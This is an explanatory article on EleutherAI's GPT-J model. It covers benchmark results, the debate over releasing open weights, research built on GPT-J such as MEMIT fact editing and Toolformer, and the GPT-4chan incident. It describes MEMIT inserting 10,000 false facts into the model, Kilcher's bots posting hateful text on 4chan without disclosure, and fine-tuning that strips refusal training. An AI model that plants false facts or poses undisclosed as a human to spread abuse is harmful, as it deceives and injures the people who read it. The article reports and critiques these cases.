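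GPT-J did best at arithmetic. Given the question "What is 75*10?", it answered 750, then wrote seven more questions, such as −2 + 0.0899, and answered them all correctly. The Pile contains a large set of mathematics exercises from DeepMind, which probably explains both the format and the accuracy. Because GPT-J generated the extra questions itself, they may also have been familiar ones. In later tests, however, it was better at arithmetic than GPT-3 models of similar size. It was also more accurate on sums that occur often in the Pile than on rarer ones.

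For another prompt, GPT-J had to prove that every cyclic group is abelian. A group is a set with an operation for combining its elements, such as the integers with addition. It is cyclic if repeating the operation on a single element a (or its inverse) produces all the others, and abelian if the order in which elements are combined makes no difference. The proof takes one line, since any two elements can be written as aᵐ and aⁿ, and combining them in either order gives aᵐ⁺ⁿ. GPT-J twice covered the case of a group with one element, introduced two symbols without defining them, and then wrote "Note that G is an abelian group", which it was supposed to prove. After several circular equations, it concluded that G was abelian. Komatsuzaki commented that the model could imitate the style of a proof but was far from human accuracy.

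The method of choosing tokens also affected GPT-J's answers. Komatsuzaki gave the model a passage about badgers and asked whether a wolverine was the same as a badger. It answered correctly in one sentence when the most probable token was always chosen. When tokens were picked at random from the most likely ones that together made up 90% of the probability, GPT-J wrote that both animals were canids, members of the dog family. Komatsuzaki thought both answers reached the right conclusion, but the second ends by denying any difference between the animals.

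GPT-J did worse without a passage to rely on. When prompted for fun facts about geese, it described them as the world's biggest birds of prey and gave their flying speed first as 1,000 miles per hour, then as up to 40. When prompted to complete a piece of code for attention, it used plausible names, but the code ended before any calculation.

### Later tests

In 2022 EleutherAI compared GPT-J with a public model of 6.7 billion parameters from Meta's Fairseq project. GPT-J was clearly worse on HellaSwag and better on LAMBADA by about the same margin. Its weakness on HellaSwag was therefore not caused by using OpenAI's figures for comparison, but EleutherAI could not explain it. Adding five worked examples to the input raised GPT-J's average score by 5.3 points and the Fairseq model's by 0.5.

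*Task Contamination* (2023) includes results from outside EleutherAI on six other tests, again with a few worked examples. Meta released OPT-6.7B in 2022 and LLaMA-7B in 2023. The "Baseline" column shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Test | Baseline | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 52.7 | 46.6 | 50.5 | 62.8 | 48.0 |
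| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 56.3 | 46.5 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?) | 55.0 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50.9 | 79.5 | 91.7 | 87.4 | 93.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 68.4 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.5 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 57.7 |

GPT-J beat the baseline only on SST-2 and MRPC. Its MRPC score is strange because GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, scored lower, and GPT-J failed at the other tasks that involve comparing sentences. Without MRPC, GPT-J averages 53.4, against 59.7 for Davinci, 60.7 for OPT-6.7B and 63.0 for LLaMA-7B.

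OpenAI reported that its largest GPT-3 model scored 92% on COPA with worked examples, but Davinci scored 47% on the same test in these results. The low scores for both GPT-J and Davinci may therefore partly reflect how the questions were put. The comparison between models is safer than the absolute numbers, and by 2023 it favoured LLaMA-7B, which is only slightly larger than GPT-J.

Simply making models bigger had raised scores less on the original four tests. A later version of GPT-J's results table, in the README copied on Ecosyste.ms, includes MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. MT-NLG averaged 78.0, less than nine points above GPT-J, though it had almost 90 times as many parameters.

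## What people did with GPT-J and the dispute over releasing it

### The case for release

EleutherAI gave its reasons for releasing large models in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The first was safety research. EleutherAI thought that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be a scaled-up transformer with no fundamentally new ideas in it, so it wanted researchers to study transformers before they became dangerous. Some of that work requires the weights, especially interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Small public models were not enough, because some abilities appear only in large ones. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that another model of that scale would not either. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such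 a model might do.

The second reason was that secrecy would not work. EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of GPT-3's damage by publishing the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Several well-funded companies were already training large models. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It offered no data for either percentage.

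EleutherAI also discussed propaganda in the post, comparing language models to "Photoshop for text" and arguing that society had to develop defences against fake text, as it had lived with faked photographs. It also argued that companies that sold access to their models but withheld the weights could claim to have contributed to safety at almost no cost, while cheap troll farms carried on as before. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released a model, and that the most it could do was give academics and others with few resources a chance to study the technology.

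Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in June 2021 that GPT-J's release was a sign of a "multi-polar AI world", in which more and more developers would make their own choices about how to build and distribute AI. He did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments but was glad it had published them. He also wondered whether Google supplied the computing power because it wanted language models to spread across the internet.

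*Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) describes a more ordinary motive for Google's support. In 2019 Google sponsored roughly $25,000 to $50,000 of computing for each of three projects that built models like GPT-2. Code written for TPUs encouraged people to keep using TPUs, and the published models were good advertising. If Google supported GPT-J for the same reasons, it may never have had a policy on the spread of language models.

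The 2019 projects also weaken EleutherAI's second argument. According to the post, if volunteers with donated computing power could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could. But all three projects depended on the same sponsor. In one, Leahy tried to copy GPT-2 as an undergraduate, but his model was much weaker than the original. In another, two master's students at Brown University matched GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it. A published paper was therefore enough for capable people with a sponsor to reproduce the model, but they are a much smaller group than "anyone".

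### Research that needed the weights

The research argument has better support. For example, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used GPT-J to test MEMIT, a method for changing thousands of facts in a model at once. MEMIT builds on ROME, which rewrites one fact at a time in a single layer.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-J retrieves facts. They took 501 true statements that the model completed correctly and added random noise to the vectors for the subject, which made the right answer less probable. They then restored one vector in one layer to its original value and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The results pointed to the feed-forward blocks of layers 3 to 8, acting on the last token of the subject's name.

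Suppose the aim is to make GPT-J complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". MEMIT searches for a vector that produces this answer when it replaces the vector for "Jordan" in layer 8. It then adjusts the second feed-forward matrix in each of the six layers so that each contributes about a sixth of the necessary change. The adjustment to a layer's matrix is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

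Each column of K is the input that the matrix receives for one edited subject, and the matching column of R is the desired change in the matrix's output. C summarizes the matrix's inputs for ordinary text and limits changes that would affect many of them, which protects the model's other facts. The six matrices contain about 400 million parameters, or 7% of the model.

In the main experiment, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J. They measured how often the model then ranked the false answer above the true one, both for the original prompt and for rephrased versions, and how often it still ranked the true answer higher for similar subjects, such as other basketball players. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these three percentages, which is low if any one of them is low.

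| Method | New fact preferred | Preferred when rephrased | Similar subjects unaffected | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without edits | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEND (a second network computes the edits) | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning inserted the facts but badly damaged the model's writing. A measure of how varied its text was fell by more than half, compared with less than 1% for MEMIT. MEND barely changed the model. MEMIT did some damage too, lowering the model's score for similar subjects by ten points. It also works in only one direction, so teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple does not teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook.

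MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits. GPT-J fitted on a single 48 GB graphics processor, while the larger GPT-NeoX-20B required two. The researchers worked at universities and had a grant for AI alignment from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Their work was very close to the kind EleutherAI had hoped for, and nobody could have done it through OpenAI's paid service. Meng and colleagues also warned that a malicious user could use the same method to insert false information into a model.

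Later work on GPT-J exposed limits to the method. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits one after another instead of all at once. GPT-J deteriorated slowly, then collapsed after about 1,400 edits. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) still used GPT-J, alongside the newer Llama 3 and Mistral, but edited layers 2 to 4. Other researchers had found that the noise experiment does not always identify the best layers to change. There is therefore stronger evidence that MEMIT can edit facts than that it locates them.

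Meta used GPT-J to build Toolformer, a model that can call on a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering program. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J produce most of its own training data. They gave it a few examples of each tool in use, and it generated possible calls at places in ordinary web text where a tool might help. They ran these calls and kept only those whose results made GPT-J clearly better at predicting the next words. For example, a calculator result of 0.29 helps to predict "29%" in a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the useful calls left in.

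On three tests of completing factual statements, Toolformer scored 5 to 19 points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools, and it also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But in 98% of cases it used the question-answering program, which was itself a language model trained to answer such questions. The result shows that a small model can learn when to use another program, but it is little evidence of which facts GPT-J had learned. Toolformer is also weaker evidence for EleutherAI's argument than MEMIT is, because Meta could have used one of its own large models.

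Companies also built on GPT-J. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction, based one of its early models on it. In 2023 the software company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J to follow instructions and called the result Dolly, and Nomic AI did much the same to make GPT4All-J. MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware, adopted GPT-J as one of its standard tests, which require a model that every chipmaker can run.

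### GPT-4chan

The best-known misuse of GPT-J came a year after its release. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, presented GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The data came from a public research collection of more than 134 million posts, according to the essay *Automated Trolling*. He then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ without revealing that they were bots. The Gradient, an AI magazine, reports that they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. The number of posts eventually exposed them.

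Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer accepted that there could be reasons to train and test such a model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, replied that no ethics board would have approved an experiment on forum users without their consent. Oakden-Rayner wanted researchers to apply for access and describe their plans, as they do for some medical datasets.

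Hugging Face at first left the weights up and disabled only the box for trying the model on its website. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought the model could help researchers study the limitations of such systems. The company then hurriedly added a feature for restricting access, and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the company made the block indefinite because it could not ensure that people used the model only for research. By then people had downloaded the weights more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

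Kilcher defended himself by asking for a concrete example of harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2 or GPT-J did not. This resembles EleutherAI's argument about GPT-3, that one more release adds little when the important step has already happened. A problem with this reasoning is that each release can be used to justify the next. The Gradient answered that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves an abuser work, and that a lack of proven harm after a few days means very little. Kilcher had at least withheld the code for the bots. By June 2022 he could also have used EleutherAI's stronger public model, GPT-NeoX-20B, so the project depended more on open weights in general than on GPT-J.

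Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was "significantly better" than similar models at giving truthful answers (Fortune, 2022). The Gradient found a more mundane explanation for its multiple-choice score on the test, TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. GPT-3, GPT-J and GPT-4chan all scored below random guessing, so fine-tuning could have raised the score just by making the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly.

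On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, published a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. About 360 people had signed it by early July. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, and did not criticize the release of GPT-J. In 2023 security researchers reported that criminals were selling a tool, apparently based on GPT-J, for writing fraudulent emails.

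### How much the release changed

The largest AI companies had little use for GPT-J's weights. By the spring of 2022, companies and well-funded laboratories had built at least nine models comparable to the full GPT-3, including DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM. The main obstacles to building such models were a lack of computing power and engineering experience, and the weights of a much smaller model did not help with either. PaLM did use GPT-J's parallel layers, but Google could have adopted those from a description alone.

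EleutherAI was therefore right that secrecy would not stop well-funded developers from building models like GPT-3, but wrong that almost anyone could build one. Its own largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Outside researchers had to wait until May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper, for Meta to offer them the weights of a model as large as GPT-3, OPT-175B.

The release mattered most to people who could not train a large model themselves. Huang notes that academics and individuals can usually only fine-tune models that others have trained. Huang estimates that fine-tuning Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Training GPT-J took more than 3,000 times as much computation. The release spared users that training, whether they wanted to study a model's memory or flood a forum with abuse. The research supports EleutherAI's case,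 but EleutherAI largely dismissed the harm from such abuse in its argument about the most dangerous 1%.

Some people concerned about AI safety also objected that open models speed up AI research and leave less time to make powerful systems safe. EleutherAI's members replied that their models were too far behind the best ones to make much difference. Komatsuzaki's own views are poorly documented. An interviewer asked Komatsuzaki in June 2022 whether publishing GPT-J had brought the arrival of very powerful AI closer. The hosts of Unsupervised Learning spent about eight minutes of their 2023 episode with Komatsuzaki on open and closed models.

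### Copyrighted books in the Pile

EleutherAI's openness also exposed it to complaints about copyright, because outsiders could check its training data, the Pile, but not OpenAI's. In *Open-sourced GPT-J*, Rickard (2021) noted that the Pile contained "dumps from private ebook torrent sites" and suspected that OpenAI might be using the same books.

In 2025 EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed text. Developers can use it to avoid the problem in new models, but it doesn't fix the problem in GPT-J, which was trained on the original Pile and is still available for anyone to download.

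### Open weights in 2026

The research case for open models still has support. Turing Post, introducing an interview with Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2, describes them as the main place where experimentation still happens, even though most people rely on closed models. But the models are now more capable. A company that runs its own model can block a user or refuse a request, but it has no such control over a copy that someone has downloaded. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. EleutherAI's current work on safeguards addresses this problem.

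In 2021 EleutherAI could point out that GPT-3 had come first and had done no catastrophic harm. Developers of open models can still make this argument, because open models still trail the best closed ones. But it holds only if the gap is long enough for people to learn whether a new level of ability is dangerous before anyone can download a model that has it.
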